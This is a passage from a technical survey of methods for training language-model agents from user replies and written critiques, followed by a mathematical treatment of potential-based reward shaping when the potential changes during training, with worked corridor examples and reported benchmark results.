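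The best method that used only the user's reply scored 33%, and a small model that used only the agent's answer did almost as well at 32%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% with the reply alone but only 20% to 21% when it was also given the answer, apparently because it classified changes of topic as dissatisfaction. OpenClaw-RL's judge also uses both, but it is instructed to treat unrelated replies as neutral. The data set is small, but it is one of the few that record what users thought instead of what an observer inferred.

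### What can be repaired

Voting reduces random errors by the judge. If each vote is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But if the judge misclassifies "Actually, change it to blue" as a complaint, it will probably make the same mistake in all three votes.

Filtering can remove much more noise. Jin and colleagues' method for learning from corrections gained 23.4 points on the test with user preferences when they filtered the data, compared with only 2.5 points when they didn't. They dropped users who gave little meaningful feedback and discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer. The method therefore still depends on a reward model that someone must first train to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

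A filter of this kind may also throw out the most useful corrections, those that supply information the model lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on pairs in which only one answer had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, but 72% when it needed feedback.

Some methods reduce the need for filtering. When Kleine Buening and colleagues showed a model an unrelated reply, such as a new arithmetic question after a request for an email, the probabilities of the original answer hardly changed, so the reply had almost no effect on training. Training on unfiltered WildChat conversations with their method raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 49.3% to 50.7%, while training on conversations selected for feedback raised it to 51.9%. The unfiltered conversations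 lowered the model's score on hard maths and coding questions from 14.0 to 13.4.

Personas and separate models help when people disagree. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the win rate for personalisation was 61.0% with a reward model that was given the persona and 52.7% with one that was not. Continued training can also help a model adapt to a lasting change in preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. But a persona doesn't show whether a silent customer was satisfied, or whether the courier or the agent caused a delay. In the shop, the database check can settle some of these cases because it does not depend on the customer's mood.

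None of these repairs reliably stops a user who gives misleading feedback on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmful feedback from honest feedback, and they call for transparency and consent when developers train on conversations. *OpenClaw-RL* warns that a model trained on one person's conversations may learn private information, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

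## The case for using feedback without reducing it to one score

OpenClaw-RL's judge reduces a customer's reply to +1, 0 or −1, and many reward models reduce a critique to one number. Some researchers think this throws away most of what people write. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare a critique that calls an answer redundant but correct with one that calls an answer compact but full of typos. Both answers might get 0.8, which doesn't show that the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

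Luo and colleagues add that many comments have no obvious score, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?". Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. Praise is easier to get on a simple maths problem than on a difficult program, which skews training on a mixture of the two.

Language models can use comments without a score. If a user complains about an answer, the model can often write a better one, but the improvement lasts only for that conversation. The five methods below are meant to make it permanent.

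### Scoring each phrase

*Text2Grad* stays closest to ordinary rewards. GPT-4o writes critiques of sample answers and lists the good and bad phrases in each, and a smaller model learns to do the same. During the policy's training, the smaller model critiques every new answer. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a bad phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. PPO trains the policy on these rewards.

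Rewards placed within the answer have more effect on the tokens before them than rewards given at the end. With typical discounting, a penalty 20 tokens before the end affects earlier tokens about 2.8 times as much as the same penalty at the last token.

In one example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The annotation marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as bad phrases, but the fault is an omission, which has no tokens to penalise. The rewards make those two phrases less likely without making the missing information more likely.

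The smaller model also has to find the right phrases. On code, it found 71% of the tokens labelled bad, and 84% of the tokens it marked as bad had that label. On general questions, these figures fell to 22% and 46%. Even so, *Text2Grad*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports consistently better results on summaries, code and question answering than training with a single score.

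### Comparing probabilities with and without the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, get a number for every token without a separate reward model. Distillation normally means training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a user's reply as that information. They give the model the original request x, the reply o and an instruction to use the reply as guidance. The model then re-evaluates its old answer y instead of writing a new one, as it does with OpenClaw-RL's hints.

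The advantage of token i is the log-ratio of its probabilities with and without the reply:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here π is the policy and y_<i stands for the tokens before token i. The log-ratio is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. The update treats both probabilities in the ratio as fixed, so the model cannot improve the result by ignoring the reply.

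In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
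| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model carried on instead of stopping. The later words get almost none, because "water is wet" is a natural continuation once the comma is there. A score of −1 for the whole answer would have made "YES" less likely too.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compute the log-ratio only for the tokens in the answer. Hübotter and colleagues also compute it for the most likely alternative tokens at each position. If the reply raises the probability of stopping after "YES" from 0.30 to 0.95, stopping gets a log-ratio of +1.15, even though the model did not stop.

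Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on recent problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct program from the same group of attempts if there was one. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts.

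The text produced only part of this gain. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages only, 42.6% with correct programs only, and 48.3% with both. The model wrote the correct programs itself, but the tests identified them, so the pass-or-fail result still mattered a great deal.

Self-distillation can run even without text feedback, by showing the model a successful attempt when it re-evaluates a failed one. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2% accuracy, against 66.6% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from one of the ten comparisons, in which the Olmo3 model scored 80.0% on chemistry questions with self-distillation and 56.7% with GRPO. In the other nine, self-distillation led by only about 1 point on average.

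There is less evidence that user replies work better than scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their trained models with the untrained ones and with a model trained to imitate the logged answers, but not with a model trained on scores for the same replies. Qwen3-4B gained the most, with its win rate on AlpacaEval rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

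### Doing at the first attempt what the model does after feedback

Self-distillation re-evaluates the old answer, while Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a new one. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique and makes a second attempt. Training then makes a good second attempt more likely as a response to the original request without the critique.

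A second attempt's advantage is its task reward minus the average task reward of the group's first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts at the jacket order succeeds, and all four second attempts do. Each second attempt then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the baseline were the average reward of the second attempts, as in ordinary GRPO, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the four successes.

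A second method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. This helps most when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, reward-only training needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate how the policy should change, but a model trained to predict critiques can learn from every failure.

In the experiments, Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques and Llama-3.1-8B was the learner. The table shows the learner's results on first attempts after training, without a critique. The first three tasks are puzzles, MATH500 is a set of maths problems, and LitBench tests story writing.

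| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

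In the fourth column, the prompt included critiques during training, and GRPO rewarded the model for its two attempts but did not train it to produce the better answer on the first attempt. On most tasks, its first attempts were no better than with ordinary GRPO, so including feedback in the prompt was not enough.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. Learning from second attempts then worked less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge, which a user or a less capable critic could not have supplied.

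### Asking for an answer that earns praise

Luo and colleagues train a *feedback-conditional policy*, which learns what kind of answer leads to what kind of feedback. A model answers many questions, and GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each answer. The policy then learns to produce each answer from its critique followed by the question. Bad answers are useful training data too, because their critiques identify them as bad. After training, the user puts praise in front of a question to prompt the kind of answer that would earn it.

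With enough data, the policy would approach this distribution:

π(answer | question, feedback) ∝ π_ref(answer | question) × p(feedback | question, answer)

Here π_ref is the original model, and p is the probability that the reviewer would give that feedback. Suppose the original model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Asking for a "correct and clear" answer raises the share of correct answers to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 82%.

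In a second stage, the policy writes new answers with praise in the prompt, and the reviewer critiques them. The policy then trains on each answer paired with the critique it received, so it learns to associate poor answers with criticism instead of praise.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is fair because GRPO trained on numerical scores from the same reviewer that gave the feedback-conditional policy its feedback. The average over five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7% with the feedback-conditional policy and to 38.4% with GRPO. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the policy averaged 47.8%. GRPO averaged 43.9%, or 47.5% when GRPO started from a model already trained on correct answers.

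These results show that a model can learn from critiques about as well as from scores, at least in maths, but they do not show that reducing feedback to a score loses much. Luo and colleagues chose reasoning tasks because score-based training is particularly strong there. A score may lose more on tasks where an answer can be good or bad in many ways.

The policy learned what the critiques meant. On MATH500, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism, compared with 63.8% for the original model. But the method still used some numbers. Scores from GPT-5-nano determined which comments counted as praise, and the first stage used one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

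Some praise also destabilised training. When the prompts asked for concise answers, the policy wrote shorter ones, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and the next round of training shortened them further. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

### A critic that writes its judgement

The methods so far mostly deal with single answers. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to longer tasks, including the customer service tasks in τ-bench. An actor is a policy, and a critic is a model that estimates how well each action will turn out. The critic normally outputs a number, but here it writes a forecast and an assessment.

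In one conversation, a customer wants two exchanges, but the shop's rules allow the agent to modify the order only once. The agent is about to submit the first exchange. The critic predicts that this will work but that the second exchange will then fail. The model uses this critique to revise the action, and instead asks the customer whether she wants to change anything else. Training then teaches the policy to ask that question in the same situation.

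The critic can learn such forecasts from single recorded steps, without needing the end of every conversation. For each step, it predicts what will happen next and combines the step and the prediction into a short description. It then trains to predict that description from the state and action before the step. Q-learning updates its numerical estimates in much the same way. Learning from single steps also lets the method use a replay buffer. One language model fills all the roles, with a different prompt for each.

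Hong and colleagues compared this method with PPO and GRPO on two models. "20 Questions" is a guessing game. The agents trained on retail tasks but not on airline tasks.

| Task | PPO, 7B model | GRPO, 7B model | Written critic, 7B model | PPO, 32B model | GRPO, 32B model | Written critic, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths problems | 52.3% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 73.4% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
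| 20 Questions | 17.2% | 18.4% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| τ-bench, retail | 31% | 32% | 42% | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| τ-bench, airline | 14% | 11% | 22% | 41% | 39% | 43% |

The written critic helped most on tasks with several turns, but with the larger model, its lead over the better of the two baselines shrank from 10 points to 4 on retail tasks and from 8 to 2 on airline tasks. The larger model had also been trained on written reasoning beforehand, so size may not be the only cause.

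The forecasts seem to be essential. When Hong and colleagues had the 7B model revise its actions after reading four earlier attempts instead of a forecast, it succeeded on 24% of retail tasks, fewer than when it was trained with GRPO.

### Is the log-ratio a reward?

The log-ratio works like a dense learned reward, because a trained model gives every token a number and an ordinary policy-gradient update uses those numbers. Hübotter and colleagues present their method as GRPO with different advantages and describe every language model as implicitly a process reward model. The sum of an answer's log-ratios depends on the answer, so the log-ratios lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. In this method they also replace the task reward altogether.

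Feedback-conditional policies also have an implicit reward. Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal policy maximises the log-probability of praise, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the reviewer example, the implicit reward is log 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for a correct answer and log 0.05 ≈ −3.0 for a wrong one.

Song and colleagues similarly object that *Text2Grad* ultimately turns text back into the same kind of numerical signal that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. But their own method of learning from second attempts also multiplies each update by a number based on the task reward. Any method that trains a model by gradient updates has to turn feedback into numbers at some point.

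In one experiment, Hübotter and colleagues averaged all the log-ratios in an answer and gave every token that average, so that each answer had only one score, as in GRPO. This worked less well than using separate log-ratios but still significantly better than GRPO. A single score can therefore be quite useful if it reflects detailed feedback and not just success or failure.

More importantly, some feedback can introduce behaviour that the agent has not tried, whereas an ordinary reward can only make the agent's own actions more or less likely. A critique can lead to a different second attempt, and a log-ratio can favour a token that the model did not choose. Corrections in these methods can direct the agent as well as evaluate it. *Text2Grad* processes the whole critique but keeps only its evaluation of the agent's output.

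Kleine Buening and colleagues link the log-ratio to rewards more formally. Under assumptions they call idealised, the log-ratio of a whole answer, averaged over possible replies, equals the user's hidden reward for that answer minus a normalising term. This term also depends on the answer, so the averaged log-ratio and the hidden reward may rank answers differently.

The assumption that a reply is evidence about which answer the model gave also fits complaints badly. Suppose the model answers "YES" 40% of the time and "YES, water is wet." 60% of the time, and users complain only about the longer answer. A complaint then raises the probability that the model gave the longer answer from 0.6 to 1. The log-ratio is +0.51, which would reward the answer the user disliked.

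In practice, the log-ratio usually has the right sign because the prompt presents the reply as guidance. A feedback-conditional policy instead treats feedback as evidence of the answer's quality, so harsh criticism in its prompt produces bad answers. The same complaint can therefore lead a model to write better or worse answers, depending on how the prompt introduces it.

### Objections and replies

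All these methods depend on how well a model interprets feedback. If the model cannot interpret an error message, the message will change its probabilities in ways that don't help. Self-distillation did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its advantage over GRPO grew with model size. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* likewise relies on a model that can make plausible forecasts and improve its own actions.

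Defenders reply that the model does not have to understand everything at the start. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine very hard programming problems. On most of the hard problems they tested, the model almost never succeeded right after reading feedback on one attempt. But many rounds of self-distillation found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Independent attempts by the untrained model did so in 41.5% of runs, and attempts with the feedback kept in the prompt did so in 35.6%. Small corrections can apparently add up even when no single piece of feedback is enough. For weaker models, Hübotter and colleagues suggest mixing the log-ratio with GRPO's advantage, which helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

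Wrong feedback is a more serious problem, because a model that interprets it correctly will learn the mistake. Suppose a customer insists that the agent should have changed her order without asking for identification. Self-distillation would make the agent less likely to check identity in later conversations. Luo and colleagues require feedback that is not deceptive, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when feedback is misleading.

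Song and colleagues' method protects best against bad critiques because it scores each second attempt with the task reward. If a quarter of the first attempts succeeded and a bad critique then leads to a failed second attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the model becomes less likely to repeat it. This works only if the task reward can detect the mistake. For example, the shop's database check would miss a skipped identity check if the final database were still correct.

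For conversations without a task reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt that introduces the user's reply. The shop could instruct the model never to treat a request to skip identification as guidance. The model would still have to apply the principles correctly to replies nobody had foreseen.

The third objection is that no theorem connects the trained policy with the task reward. For self-distillation this is true. Hübotter and colleagues state that its advantages are biased with respect to expected reward, unlike those of the form of GRPO they used. The other methods have partial guarantees:

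- Luo and colleagues prove that their ideal policy gives only correct answers if the reviewer always praises correct answers and never praises wrong ones. Real reviewers make mistakes.
- Song and colleagues prove that learning from second attempts follows the task reward on average if each update includes an importance weight. They leave the weight out because it made training unstable. If every token in a 100-token answer is 10% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.
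- Hong and colleagues prove that the true value of an action can be recovered from their critic's text. They assume that the critic has finished learning, that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, and that combining two descriptions has the same effect inside the model as adding discounted values.

Hong and colleagues also assume that critiques can be ranked from worst to best, for example by sentiment, so their guarantee depends on the text containing something equivalent to a score.

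Defenders can reply that a reward model trained on comments also usually lacks a theorem when it replaces the task reward, and that people can still measure success separately after training. Programs can do most of that checking on code, puzzles and τ-bench. But user replies are most useful for qualities such as tact, which programs cannot check, and for those qualities a developer has neither a theorem nor a reliable test.

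## What the mathematics allows when the reward changes during training

People rarely finish giving feedback before training starts. A shop manager may decide halfway through that the agent should check the stock sooner, and a supervisor who has dealt with one mistake will comment on the next. If a designer keeps turning these remarks into rewards, the reward changes while the agent is learning. The classical theorem on potential-based shaping does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed potential.

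### Revised rules and changing inputs

A shaping reward can vary from step to step while the rule that defines it stays fixed. Suppose the potential rises by 0.2 for each item the customer service agent has ticked off a checklist. The potential changes during the conversation but the rule does not, so the classical theorem applies as long as the state includes the checklist. If the designer raises the value of the stock check to 0.4 during training, the rule itself changes. Bahrpeyma reserves the term "dynamic reward shaping" for changes to the rule. Potentials that follow the current step of a plan, or the agent's beliefs about something it cannot see, usually have fixed rules, although researchers often describe them as dynamic.

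Timing matters too. The difficulties below arise when someone revises the reward within a training run, which Eureka never does.

### The theorem for changing potentials

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change during training if each state counts with the potential it had when the agent arrived there. Let Φₖ be the potential in force when the agent arrives at state s, and Φₖ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives at the next state, s′. The shaping term is:

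F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

In Bahrpeyma's restatement, the theorem has three assumptions:

- Shaping does not affect the task reward or the probabilities of moving between states.
- Each potential is known at the time the agent visits the state.
- Either the task goes on forever, with γ below 1 and all the potentials within fixed bounds, or it ends and the final potential is fixed in advance, normally at zero.

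The task then ranks all policies in the same order with shaping as without it. The proof is almost the same as for a fixed potential. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] + …

The γΦ₁(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁(s₁) from the second, because both use the version of Φ in use when the agent arrived at s₁. The same happens at every later state, so only −Φ₀(s₀) remains. If the sum starts at a later state s, the remaining term is −Φₖ(s). This term is fixed before the agent chooses its next action, so it lowers the value of every action by the same amount.

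An agent can settle on a policy even if the potential never settles, contrary to what earlier researchers had argued. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with deliberately useless potentials in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The potentials never settled in either version, but the agents still learned the shortest route, more slowly than an agent without shaping.

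The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Using one version at both ends

A programmer might easily use a single version of the potential for both ends of a step, giving γΦₖ(s′) − Φₖ(s). Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the consequence. If the potential changes before the next step, the two terms for the state in between no longer cancel. They leave a residual:

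γᵏ⁺¹·[Φₖ(sₖ₊₁) − Φₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁)]

In the five-state corridor, the potentials were 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for states 0 to 3, with γ = 0.9. If they double just after the agent reaches state 1, the residual is 0.9 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.225. If the agent is still in state 0, the residual is zero because that state's potential stays at zero. The return therefore depends on where the agent was when the potentials changed.

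If the potentials double after the first step of every episode, the agent can learn to avoid the loss. The table assumes that stepping back from state 0 leaves the agent where it is.

| What the agent does | No shaping | Correct versions | One version at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Waits one step in state 0, then walks | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

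If the shaping reward uses the same version of the potential function for both states in a transition, the agent gets more reward by waiting until the potentials have doubled. A single unannounced revision would do less damage, because it would distort the rewards of only one episode and the agent could not learn to anticipate it.

Revising the potential only between episodes avoids the residual. In the experiments by Keddouri and colleagues, a language model turns instructions such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" into weights for five features of the state, and the potential is the weighted sum of those features. The weights change only between episodes, so the residual cannot explain why frequent revisions made some of the agents collapse. The rewards in the agents' replay buffer are a more likely cause.

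### Correct in the end, but wrong for a while

The theorem compares policies after learning. It does not cover how long learning takes or how the agent behaves in the meantime, and each revision of the reward can undo some of the agent's progress.

Suppose the corridor agent has learned the correct values for state 1. Without shaping, they would be 0.81 for stepping forward and 0.66 for stepping back. Shaping subtracts the state's potential of 0.25, leaving 0.56 and 0.41. If the potentials then double, the correct values become 0.31 and 0.16. The agent mostly steps forward, so it corrects that estimate first. It then compares 0.31 for stepping forward with an outdated 0.41 for stepping back, and wrongly prefers stepping back until it has tried that action again.

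With a fixed potential, shaping has the same effect as setting the agent's initial estimates. Devlin and Kudenko show that this equivalence fails once the potential changes, because the initial estimates cannot include later revisions. The designer could reset the estimates after each revision, but that would erase what the agent had learned. A changing potential can therefore keep guiding exploration in a way that initial estimates cannot, but it causes temporary mistakes like the one above.

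### Potentials that depend on the learner

Devlin and Kudenko present their proof as justifying existing methods that learn the potential during training. Bahrpeyma is more cautious. A potential that follows a preset schedule causes no difficulty, since adding a clock to the state is enough, but some methods compute the potential from the agent's own value estimates or current policy.

The shaping terms still cancel along any single path. However, policies must be compared under the same reward rule, and here a different policy might have produced different potentials. The guarantee then applies only to a larger process whose state includes the agent's estimates. Bahrpeyma argues that a guarantee for this larger process does not imply that the best policies of the original task stay the same.

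Potentials based on comments usually have this problem because supervisors respond to what the agent is currently doing. If the agent stops skipping the stock check, for example, supervisors stop commenting on stock checks.

### Rewards in the replay buffer

An off-policy agent's replay buffer contains old rewards. Keddouri and colleagues used a buffer of 5,000 episodes and, in their most extreme condition, asked the language model for new weights before every episode. The buffer could therefore contain rewards from thousands of versions of the potential, and a training batch of 32 episodes could include rewards from as many as 32 versions.

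Suppose the corridor agent's buffer contains a step from state 1 to state 2 and a step back, both recorded before the potentials doubled. The trainer can keep the stored shaping rewards or recompute them. The last row of the table shows a mistake in which the trainer updates the potential of the state the agent enters but not the one it leaves.

| Potentials used | Step from 1 to 2 | Step from 2 to 1 | Discounted total for the loop |
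|---|---|---|---|
| Old at both ends | 0.20 | −0.275 | −0.05 |
| New at both ends | 0.40 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Old for the state left, new for the state entered | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.61 |

Under the mistaken method, looping forever from state 1 appears to be worth 3.18 and walking to the goal 1.62, so the agent has the same incentive as the bicycle that rode in circles. A reward of 0.65 would be correct for a single step from 1 to 2 during which the potentials doubled. Giving that reward to every stored copy of the step treats the potentials as if they doubled every time.

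Leaving the old rewards unchanged can also cause problems once the buffer contains newer steps. If the agent learns from a new copy of the step forward and an old copy of the step back, the loop earns 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.275 ≈ 0.15. This mismatch matters because agents take different steps at different stages of training, so the mixture of old and new rewards differs between kinds of step. If the mixture were the same for every kind, the average reward would also have potential form, with the average of the potentials.

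Saving both potentials with each step records the exact reward the agent received. It does not solve this problem, because the potentials cancel along the agent's original path, while a training batch draws its steps from many paths.

Recomputing the potentials of both states in each stored transition under the current potential function is safer. The whole buffer then has shaping rewards from one fixed potential, and the classical theorem applies until the next revision. Each revision gives the agent a new learning problem with the same best policies but different values. If the revisions stop early enough, the rest of training is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. The theory does not establish how well an agent learns while the revisions continue.

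*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses this approach for simulated robot arms. Given a one-sentence goal, a vision-language model judges which of two images is closer to it. A network learns a potential from many such judgements. After each round of judgements, the method retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer. The potential is zero in final states and below 0.9 elsewhere, so the reward of 1 for reaching the goal stays positive after shaping.

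Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem as their guarantee. Bahrpeyma objects that they do not make clear whether they recompute the potential at both ends of each stored step. If they do, as seems likely from their algorithm, the classical theorem applies to each version of the potential separately. The 2012 theorem applies to a different procedure, in which each state keeps the potential it had when the agent visited it.

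The trainer can also revise the potential only at set times and empty the buffer at each revision, which wastes the experience stored in it. Keddouri and colleagues propose holding the weights fixed for long phases, which gives an exact guarantee for the shaping within each phase. But the agent starts each new phase with rewards from the previous one unless the trainer clears the buffer or recomputes the rewards in it.

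They also propose moving the weights only a fifth of the way towards the language model's latest suggestion. If a weight is 1 and the suggested value is 5, the weight becomes 1.8, then 2.44 if the suggestion stays the same. This limits how far the potential can shift per episode, but they leave open how large the resulting errors in the agent's values can be.

Because language-model training is mostly on-policy, stored rewards cause little trouble there, but the values still shift after each revision.

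### Advice about actions

Potentials score states, but people often give advice about actions, such as "check the stock before you promise anything". To express such advice, the potential can depend on the action as well, which makes the shaping term γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, point out that this can easily penalize the recommended action. If a designer sets Φ to 1 for that action and 0 for everything else, an agent that follows the advice gets a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. To prevent this, the designer would have to assign suitable potentials to everything that might follow, which requires knowing how the environment works.

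Their solution was to learn the potential. The designer writes the advice as an ordinary bonus, R†, and the agent learns a second value function Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies on average:

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping term equals the designer's bonus on average, whatever the bonus is. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero.

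This seems wrong, because the bonus of 0.5 per forward step in the corridor did change the best policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the error in the 2015 proof. When the potential depends on the action, the sum of the shaping rewards from step t onwards is −Φₜ(s, a). This sum can differ between actions, so the agent has to add Φₜ(s, a) back before it compares them. The proof added back only the initial value, Φ₀(s, a), which is correct only for the first step.

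Here is the error in the corridor, in state 1, if the agent walks forward after its next action and Φ is accurate.

| Next action | Value without shaping | Φ | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0.81 | −1.36 | 2.17 |
| Step back | 0.66 | −1.55 | 2.20 |

With shaping, the agent prefers to step back because it can then collect an extra bonus on the way forward. Adding Φ to the last column restores the original values.

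Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The original experiments had not revealed this because they used only helpful advice.

Adding back the current Φ fixed the policy but made the method useless in practice, since agents with good advice learned more slowly than agents with none. When the advice is good, Φ becomes more negative as the agent learns it. The agent then adds back the latest, most negative value, but the shaping rewards it has learned from reflect earlier, less negative values. This difference makes the agent less likely to choose the recommended action.

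The remedy that Behboudian and colleagues propose leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary values Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest:

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0. Since the advice never enters the task values, misleading advice can only delay learning, as long as the agent keeps exploring enough after ξ reaches zero. Agents with good advice learned faster than agents without advice on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task.

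The designer still has to choose how quickly the advice fades. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded bad advice out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, but a designer often does not know in advance whether the advice is good. On a hard task, the advice may also disappear before the agent has ever found the reward. Forbes and colleagues tested this method on Montezuma's Revenge, where it did not beat the plain novelty bonus. A supervisor who keeps sending new advice also delays the guarantee, which takes effect only once the influence of all advice has ended.

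### When the revised reward is the whole objective

A potential can change how an agent learns but not which policies are best. This protects the task from bad advice, but it also means that a designer who wants the agent to pursue a different goal has to change the task reward. For example, if the shop manager decides that the agent must refuse exchanges after 30 days, no potential can make refusal the best policy. Keddouri and colleagues want operators to be able to shift a team's priorities from speed to safety during training, but the operators' instructions affect only the potential. If the theorem holds, those instructions cannot change which policies are best.

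When a learned reward replaces the task reward, revising it changes the objective directly. Suppose a reward model trained on a supervisor's comments gives 0.7 to a quick promise and 0.6 to a promise after a stock check. After more comments and retraining, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8. The best action has changed, perhaps because the supervisor's wishes are clearer now, or perhaps because the model misinterpreted a comment. No invariance theorem can distinguish these cases, because there is no separate task reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma therefore treats the safety of learned rewards as an empirical question of whether the model still predicts what people want as the agent's behaviour moves away from the examples they commented on.

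A designer can still guarantee that the old and new rewards have the same best policies by making them differ only by a potential-based term. Ordinary retraining does not ensure this. If a reliable task reward exists, the designer can use the learned model as a potential alongside it, as Müller and Kudenko do.

Bahrpeyma also describes a method that revises a replacement reward whenever the agent's success rate is too low after a block of episodes. The method is proven to reach, after finitely many revisions, a reward whose best policy makes as much progress on the task as possible. The proof was possible because the task was written as a formula in temporal logic, which defines progress exactly, whereas a supervisor's comments seldom do.

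## What happens in experiments when the reward changes during training

The theorem for changing potentials guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but not that an agent will learn them. In experiments by Keddouri and colleagues, constantly revising the reward kept agents from learning a task that they learned fairly well without shaping. But other systems revise the reward throughout training and seem to benefit.

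### Steering a team with instructions

Keddouri and colleagues use the weighted sum described earlier as their potential. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, converts an operator's instructions into a weight between 0 and 5 for each of the five features. In Simple Spread, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding. The features for this task are each agent's closeness to its nearest landmark, the team's coverage of all landmarks, the avoidance of crowding, the distance between agents, and speed.

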